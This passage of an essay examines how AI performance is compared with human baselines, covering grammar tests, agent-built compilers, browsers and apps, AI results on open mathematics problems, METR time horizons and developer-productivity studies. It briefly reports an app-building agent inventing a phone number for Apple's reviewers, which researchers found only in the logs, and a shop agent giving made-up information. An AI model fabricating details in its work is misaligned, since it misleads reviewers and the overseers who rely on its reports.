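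Millière and Rathkopf use the dispute to illustrate a wider bias. Psychologists recognize that a student may pass a test without competence by cheating, or fail despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers suspect a trick when a language model does well, but treat its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability. They call this treatment of failures "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks obstacles separate from the ability under test. They suspect that it comes from a reasonable desire not to credit machines with human qualities too easily.

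That desire doesn't justify the asymmetry, but there is still reason to be suspicious of successes, because a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text has many ways to get an answer right without the ability a test is meant to measure. The remedy is to examine failures as closely as successes, and human scores as closely as both. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* observes that critics of AI rarely question how the human side of a comparison was selected and scored. In this case, only the order of the trials showed how much the human result depended on practice.

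Researchers also disagree about how to measure a model's competence. Hu and Levy suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences reflect its competence, and its answers to prompts reflect its performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* recounts another argument about grammar that supports them. Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical, and the models did poorly. Jennifer Hu and colleagues took the same sentences and compared the probabilities that models gave to correct and incorrect versions. The models then scored at or near the maximum on most types of sentence, except nested sentences, on which people were also near chance. Critics objected that nobody can measure such probabilities in people, which makes the comparison uneven in a new way. The GPT-2 result suggests a further problem with the proposal, because it also came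 from measuring probabilities, and Lampinen's study suggests that such measurements also depend on what comes before the sentence.

### Whether examples reveal an ability or teach it

The main objection to Lampinen's result is that the examples may have taught Chinchilla the task. The result would then show that the model learns quickly, not that it could already handle nested sentences.

If preparation counts against Chinchilla, it also counts against the students, who practised on nested sentences and received hundreds of corrections. Without preparation, people score near chance and the older models score at chance or below. When both are prepared, Chinchilla scores higher than people. People have a clear advantage only when they are trained and the models are not.

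This answers the charge of unfairness but doesn't show what effect the prompt had. One way to find out is to leave the difficult structure out of the prompt's examples. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) did this when it tested 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. Its examples included none of the seven, so they could show the models how to answer but not how to parse these sentences. One kind was doubly nested, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by the question "Who did the student like?" OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 each got 98% of the doubly nested sentences right.

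Giving different models the same prompt also helps separate the effect of the examples from what the models could already do. Two small models, Gemma-4B and DeepSeek-7B, scored 35% and 25% on the doubly nested sentences. The examples alone were not enough for them, so the stronger models must have relied on something more. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a small model may also be worse at learning from examples.

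People scored 32.3% on the doubly nested sentences, but this time under unfavorable conditions. They saw each word for 0.4 seconds, couldn't go back, and had five seconds to answer the question, with late answers counted as wrong. Each person judged a single test sentence after two practice items, to prevent learning. The 32.3% therefore measures first attempts under time pressure. Someone with the sentence on paper would probably do better, so the score is a poor baseline for claiming that GPT-5 understands nested sentences better than a careful reader.

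Whether a model's 98% counts in its favour also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also share their errors and uncertainty. Lakretz and colleagues were using models to develop hypotheses about how people process language. For that purpose, a model that makes few errors on doubly nested sentences is a worse match for people than one that makes many.

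Two papers test whether the ability extends to deeper nesting. Hardt, in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, reports that GPT-4, given five examples, remained highly accurate on sentences with up to four levels of nesting. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested up to six levels and paired plausible sentences with implausible ones of the same structure, such as one in which a mailman seats a waiter. Three models from 2024 and 2025, running without extended reasoning, fell from about 80% correct at one level to between 24% and 52% at six.

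Plausibility made little difference to the models at the first two levels of nesting. From the third level on, they did better on the plausible sentences, and by the sixth the gap exceeded nine percentage points. When they lost track of who did what, they apparently guessed based on who would normally do it. Madhusudan and colleagues found no consistent effect of plausibility in people, but they tested only 24 volunteers with one sentence each, and none beyond four levels, which is too little evidence to say that people avoid the same shortcut.

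*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the gap between competence and performance explains why nested sentences get gradually harder for people with each level, and that current language models offer no good explanation of this. Some models, though, do behave as if they are short of computation. When Amouyal and colleagues let DeepSeek-7B reason before answering, its score on the doubly nested sentences rose from 25% to 86%. It had no new examples to learn from, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the low score. But the much smaller Qwen-0.6B scored 27 points lower when it was allowed to reason.

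Researchers can also look for the ability inside the model before giving it any examples. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared models' internal states with their answers and found more linguistic knowledge in the internal states. Training the models to follow instructions improved the answers but hardly changed the internal measure. For nested sentences, researchers could check whether a model still encodes the inner noun as singular or plural when it reaches the verb. A model can hold information that it never uses, so they would also have to remove that information and see whether the model then chose the wrong verb.

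## A compiler, a browser and famous theorems, successes shown one at a time

A showcase spreads because an AI system got something right, usually something few people expected, whereas the car wash question became famous because models got it wrong. In three showcases from the first half of 2026, AI agents (models that work through long tasks using tools such as a command line) built a compiler, a web browser and a phone app. The people who ran these projects published detailed accounts, so readers can see much of the help the agents had and much of what went wrong.

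### The compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write one for the language C. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It can also compile the game Doom and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

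Carlini left the programming to the agents and spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that guided them. When they kept breaking old features while adding new ones, he built automatic checks to prevent it. Linux caused a different problem, because all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the new one. If Linux then failed to run, the new compiler had made a mistake in those files, so each agent could look for a different bug. This gave the agents a correct compiler to compare theirs with, which a team building a new kind of program wouldn't have. The agents had no internet access, although the model may have learned from the public code of existing compilers during training.

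The new compiler still needs GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were so unreliable that Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations are switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the fixes often broke something else. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, whose compiler projects include LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

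Carlini doesn't state how many full attempts he made with Claude Opus 4.6, but he describes how earlier models did on the same task. The first Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Claude Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. These failures make the success more informative because they show that models couldn't do the task until recently.

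Carlini makes the only comparison with human work, saying that $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. That is probably true, but he also says the code is nowhere near the quality an expert would produce, so the two costs are for compilers of different quality.

### The browser

A month earlier Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, had let agents work on a web browser for close to a week. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked at once and wrote over a million lines of code. He later told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that the number of agents peaked at about 2,000.

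Nobody could steer the agents once a run had started, so the human help came beforehand. In one of Lin's early designs, agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file, and 20 of them did only about as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for each other. A looser version removed the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. After each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Lin also gave the agents the official web standards and reference images to compare their results with.

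The browser could load pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, found them usable but a little slow. JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages, didn't work because one of the agents had switched it off while others were still building support for it. Lin's post describes the browser as built "from scratch", but the agents had brought in outside libraries, including one that arranges the elements of a page. Lin told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves, and that he never meant the browser to be a usable product.

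Lin gives no dollar cost, but he mentions "trillions of tokens", the pieces of text that models read and write. The compiler took about 2.1 billion. At the compiler's average price, a trillion tokens would cost about $9 million, although prices differ between models and Cursor may have paid less. Lin compares the agents with people only in general terms, saying that projects of this kind typically take human teams months.

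### The app

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues chose a task in which writing the code was the easy part. In the first experiment of their CRUX project, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which required publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing a review by its staff. The agent took 45 minutes to build and submit an app for breathing exercises, and Apple approved it ten days later.

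The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent changed its method without being told to and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Setting up the agent had taken about eight hours of human work and another $50.

The agent made two errors. It couldn't find the login details that the researchers gave it, so a person had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the logs. People intervened four more times, but Kapoor and colleagues attribute those cases to Apple's rules or to faults in their own set-up, such as a crash in the software running the agent. The finished app works well apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

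Before the real attempt, the researchers did two dry runs without contacting Apple's submission system. They describe one full attempt, and no human developer did the same task for comparison. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

### What a single success can establish

Kapoor and colleagues defend this kind of study by arguing that average performance and best performance are different things to measure. A benchmark needs many tasks, so each must be fairly cheap to run and easy for a program to grade. An agent may fail a task it could have done because its budget ran out or because a website's check for human users blocked it. An open-world evaluation gives an agent one long, realistic task with a generous budget, and people remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Its purpose is to find what the researchers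 call the upper bound of capability, the most that AI can currently do under favourable conditions.

One success shows that the upper bound on performance is at least that high. Carlini's experiment shows that AI agents can write a C compiler that builds Linux. The agents' failure to remove the dependence on GCC is weaker evidence that they can't do so, because they might have succeeded with better tests or a larger budget. A single success also shows little about reliability. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

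Even a low success rate can matter when failures cost little. If Apple accepted only one in ten apps submitted by agents, at $25 per submission, a spammer would pay $250 for each accepted app and have to replace any accounts that Apple closed. Kapoor and colleagues considered this serious enough to warn Apple four weeks before they published. A company that wanted to use Carlini's compiler would need different evidence, such as how often it turns correct code into a faulty program.

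The argument for treating such successes as early warnings is that what AI can do today at great expense, with help, may soon be cheap and common. Carlini gives the same reason for testing what models can "just barely achieve today". Cursor's browser shows how such a test can change expectations. In a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison recalls predicting, just before the browser's release, that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. Cursor's browser was far from complete, but it made the three-year estimate look cautious.

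Kapoor and colleagues also list failures among their ten examples of open-world evaluations, which makes the method more credible than successes alone would. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent nearly 80 hours stuck in one part of Pokémon Red, a game most children can finish in about 25 hours. An agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office lost nearly all its revenue through bad planning, excessive discounts and made-up information.

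The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. Other people can't easily repeat such an experiment, and two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do, so the results can't be used to rank systems. Judging the result may take an expert a long time. Human help makes it hard to tell how much of the success is due to the agent, and an agent with internet access may have looked up a solution instead of working it out.

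Their reporting rules address some of these problems. Evaluators should do the following:

- state what they are measuring and what the result would imply
- record when, why and how people step in
- do dry runs and report the cost
- consider monitoring the agent during the run, then analyse its logs and publish them

Kapoor and colleagues believe that the first rule would have prevented much of the dispute over the compiler and the browser. Users complained that the compiler failed on "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, and that the browser froze on its welcome page. These faults would be serious in a product, but both projects tested whether agents could work productively for days.

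The rules don't require evaluators to report how many full attempts they made or which projects they tried and abandoned. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a result came from the first attempt or was the best of several. Published logs help only if they include the failed attempts.

### Theorems without a list of failures

The same gap caused more trouble in mathematics. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. According to the announcement, as quoted by the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took this to be the price of each result, although OpenAI's wording suggests a total. He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed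 to solve. A commenter on another newsletter, Understanding AI, guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. If that is right and failures cost as much as successes, the real price per solution was at least 20 times the price of a successful attempt.

Terence Tao, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, had made a similar criticism in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. "Successes are announced and failures are not," he said. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the remark in *FrontierMath Erdős* and call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Many of the announcements concerned problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists these problems.

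The number of Erdős problems marked as solved can overstate how many were newly solved. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved". Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, and in those cases the change only recorded that someone had found or checked the old solution. An AI system that finds a forgotten proof has done something useful, but it hasn't solved an open problem.

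On 8 September, Tao (2026) complained on Mastodon about AI companies' "refusal" to disclose their negative results. He argued that this was partly why mathematicians couldn't tell which problems AI can solve and which are still too hard for it. He didn't doubt the successes, and three days later he joined 24 other Fields medallists in stating, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. They objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark.

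A test with a fixed set of problems shows how many problems the AI attempted as well as how many it solved. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems the same budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance, and required each solution in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. First Proof, a series of research-level problem sets that Howlett (2026) describes in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, also reports results for a whole set.

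In October OpenAI took a step in the same direction when it released hundreds of papers on open problems, along with figures on how many problems its unreleased model had attempted, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release in *On mass-produced math*. The table shows the success rate from the release beside those of the fixed sets.

| Set of problems | Attempted | Solved |
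|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | Not disclosed | 10, some of them in part |
| First Proof, second batch, best model, June 2026 | 10 | 6 or 7 |
| FrontierMath open problems, all AI systems, August 2026 | 50 | 3 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, each of the four other systems | 68 | 0 |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372, about 234 of them in full |

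The rates run from 0% to about 65%, mainly because the problems differ. Bloom chose his 68 problems for their difficulty and mathematical interest from those left after months of work by AI systems and people, so a low score was likely. OpenAI's 9% comes from a stronger model and from problems the company chose itself. Unlike the ten results from August, each figure shows how often a specific system succeeded on a specific set of problems, though none is a general success rate for AI in mathematics.

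Counting the failed attempts also raises the estimated cost of each result. OpenAI reports that the average result took about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted nearly 11 problems for every one on which it got a result. If the failures cost about as much as the successes, each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000, which is still cheap for research of this standard.

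People seem to have helped only a little. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. The most striking proof is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spread. It didn't come from the standard procedure and may have cost far more than average.

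### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

OpenAI still chose which 4,000 problems to try. Using a list that doesn't depend on the AI companies removes that choice too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post from 2 December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before the post, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

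This count avoids cherry-picking because it includes the problems that remain unsolved. A company can always find ten impressive proofs to publish if it makes enough attempts, but it can't raise the share solved from a fixed list of a hundred problems without solving more of them. The companies may well have concentrated on famous problems. The result would then be a poor guide to obscure ones, though the 32 problems would still have been solved.

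Ranking by mentions also relies on what mathematicians have chosen to write about. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare pairs of problems for importance. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release resolved 90 of those 500. This too is a large share of a list that OpenAI didn't draw up, but models might tend to rate the kinds of problem they can solve as important. Counting mentions has a smaller weakness, since a new proof prompts new papers about the problem, but six months of extra papers can hardly have lifted many obscure problems into the top 100.

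djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture that something always holds, and computers are well suited to searching through large numbers of cases. If most of the AI results were of this kind, they would say little about the ability to construct a long proof. Among the top 300 problems, however, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's release. The two figures aren't fully independent, because some of OpenAI's results presumably appear in both counts.

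The count leaves out cost and failed attempts. An AI system may have solved one of the 32 problems on the first try or after thousands of expensive failures. AI may have failed on all of the other 68, or nobody may have tried it on some of them. The share of problems solved is therefore not a success rate per attempt, and readers can't use it to predict whether a model will solve a new problem.

It also combines results with different amounts of human involvement. djbinder attributes the recent wave of solutions to AI systems or to people with heavy AI assistance. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, which says where the important zeros of the zeta function lie. One proof can also settle several problems, so the number of solved problems can be higher than the number of separate successes. For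 example, OpenAI's October result on the zeta function also ruled out "Siegel zeros", itself a major result.

For a human baseline, the best available figure is the pace of mathematics before AI. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and estimated that half of them are resolved within about 100 years. At a constant rate, the share resolved after t years is

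1 − 2^(−t/100)

For half a year this gives 0.35%, or about one problem in 300. At that rate, resolving 32 out of 100 would take about 56 years. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate, and the most-discussed problems may not be typical of those on Wikipedia. But the human rate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 110 to explain the difference.

This comparison measures speed on problems that mathematicians had not yet solved. The list excluded every problem they had already solved, so the selection is biased against people. The 32 solutions show that research with AI now solves famous open problems much faster than mathematicians did without it, but not how an AI system would compare with a mathematician on an ordinary week's work, which includes deciding what is worth proving.

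## Programming work, and which programmer sets the standard

Researchers have measured ordinary work more directly in programming than in mathematics. They have timed professionals on tasks that AI agents also attempted, and asked the people who run software projects to judge the agents' code. Much of this research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The results depend heavily on which programmer sets the standard, because someone who has maintained a project for years can fix in five minutes what takes a newcomer over an hour.

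### Task length in human time

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than people do.

The original test had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes people about three seconds, and the longest takes about 30 hours. For most of the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times,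 which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks METR had no usable human times, so researchers estimated their lengths.

Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve for the model's chance of success p on a task that takes people time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If h is two hours and the 80% horizon is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. The predicted success rate is then 88% on 12-minute tasks, 80% on 24-minute tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks.

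Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as the simulated office tasks did. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest in some runs but not others.

### People who gave up

METR counts only successful human attempts towards a task's length, and on the longer tasks 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Suppose that three professionals try a task, one finishes in two hours, and the others give up after six. METR would rate it as a two-hour task, so a model that solves it would get credit for two hours of human work, even though the other two professionals couldn't do it in six. Leaving out the failures therefore makes tasks look shorter and understates what models can do.

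Kwa and colleagues left out the failed attempts because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. The payment scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or quit, since they could earn more by moving on to an easier task. When the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to the professionals' results, they got a 50% time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the same paper. Kwa and colleagues considered the human figure artificially low, which would make it misleading to conclude from these two numbers that AI had overtaken professional programmers in 2025.

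*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes counting human failures as well as the model's. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task length at which the model is more reliable than METR's professionals. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and the trend pointed to human-level reliability at all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027. The idea is sound, but the human success rates come from the same payment scheme, so the measure counts people who quit for financial reasons as unable to do the task.

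A more cautious correction keeps METR's definition and treats failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer than the successful times suggest. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that this correction raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Newcomers and maintainers

The people METR hired were skilled, but they were new to the code. To find out how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (reported faults or requested changes) from one of METR's own software projects and compared how long outside contractors and the project's maintainers took to resolve them. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and both solutions were usable without changes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes. The contractors took between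 five and 18 times as long as the maintainers.

Three AI models attempted the same issues. Their success rates were about what the time-horizon curves predicted from the contractors' times, but lower than predicted from the maintainers' times. o3 had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a contractor 110 minutes. Based on the ratio of contractors' to maintainers' times on these issues, a maintainer might need only six to 22 minutes for that task. Five issues are too few to settle the ratio, and it probably shrinks on longer tasks, because a newcomer has to learn the code only once.

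METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Those workers are the right comparison for a company deciding whether to give a small, self-contained job to a contractor or an AI agent. A company that wants to know whether agents could replace its own maintainers needs to know how long those maintainers take. Contractors' times depend on their skill as well as their familiarity with the code. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it hired.

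The choice of programmer has much less effect on estimates of how fast AI is improving. If every human time were c times as long, every model's horizon would also be c times as long, so on a logarithmic scale the trend would move up by log c and keep the same slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time by that much, for example if METR's stronger programmers had tended to take the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

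### The latest estimates

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows four of these horizons and an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which Cotra (2026), a METR employee, published two months later.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
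| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The mix of tasks affects these numbers a good deal. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old test to 214 on the new one, mainly because of the different tasks and chance. In March METR also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The first four rows predate that correction.

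The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because the test contains few tasks that the newest models can't do, and the human times for long tasks are uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In a March analysis, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest ratings are more likely to be overestimates, so the errors don't cancel out. Correcting for this might reduce the newest models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction would lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about eight. Using ErnestScribbler's rates to account for failed human attempts would instead raise it to about 15 to 18 hours.

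A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's fell to seven hours and 11 minutes when METR left out public tasks, almost entirely because these included a handful of research-engineering problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them.

Human time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because people spend a fixed amount of time on the instructions. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human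 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading or working out how to submit an answer.

By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published a longer test on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

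The new test also includes work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes models designing new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scoring philosophical arguments less well than people did. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations within a year. A claim that AI can do a week of human work therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, not to a week that a programmer spends mostly deciding what to build.

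### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is METR's most widely cited study of experienced programmers. It compared their work with and without AI tools, so the standard was their own unaided speed, not the performance of an AI working alone. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

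The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI than without it, but after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

This slowdown is now a historical result, because it was measured with tools from February to June 2025. Even then, the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been slight. The developers also knew their code extremely well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. Their mistaken belief is still relevant, because it is a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of how much time AI saves them. METR has since surveyed people about such savings, but warns that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately (METR, 2026).

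In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from a wider range of projects. METR (2026) published these results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
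| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the follow-up unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more developers. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

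Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on four tasks out of five and 60% on the fifth, and that all five would take equally long without it. The real saving is 20%, but the study measures only 10% if developers never submit the fifth kind of task.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without it. Developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

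METR therefore thinks the measured savings are probably a lower bound for these developers. It also notes that the selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives an idea of how large the bias could be. Under assumptions chosen to favour high savings, its reanalysis estimated an overall speed-up of about 20%.

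The same kind of selection may have affected the original trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had withheld tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones. He also thought it would be a mistake to keep citing the result even three months later. The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows how much they value it but not how much time it saves them, since the developers in the first trial also believed they were faster.

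### Code that passes the tests

Automated tests can check whether code works, but a project's maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact. In a March 2026 study, METR (2026) examined this difference using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which an AI agent has to fix a real issue from an open-source project and pass automated tests. Four maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, covering 95 issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

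The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the patches that people had originally written for these issues, without being told which patches came from people. Their projects had accepted all 47, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. Without this control, a reader would have assumed that a competent programmer's patch would have been accepted wherever the AI's was rejected.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their automated test scores, compared with 35 points lower before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

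The human acceptance rate is based on 47 patches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. The model that scored 50% could therefore have scored anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

Some rejections of human code seem to reflect personal judgment about finishing touches. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. They also reviewed old issues without the automatic checks they normally rely on.

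METR points out that the human and AI patches were not produced under equal conditions. Human developers usually revise their work after feedback from reviewers, whereas the AI had only one attempt at each patch. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests and removed stray debugging files from the AI patches. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The study shows that passing the tests is a lower standard than getting code accepted, but it did not test how an agent would do if it could respond to a reviewer.

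Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that the tests attached to a human patch check for that particular solution and may reject another that works just as well. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one.

### Freelance projects, and why 100% is not the human score

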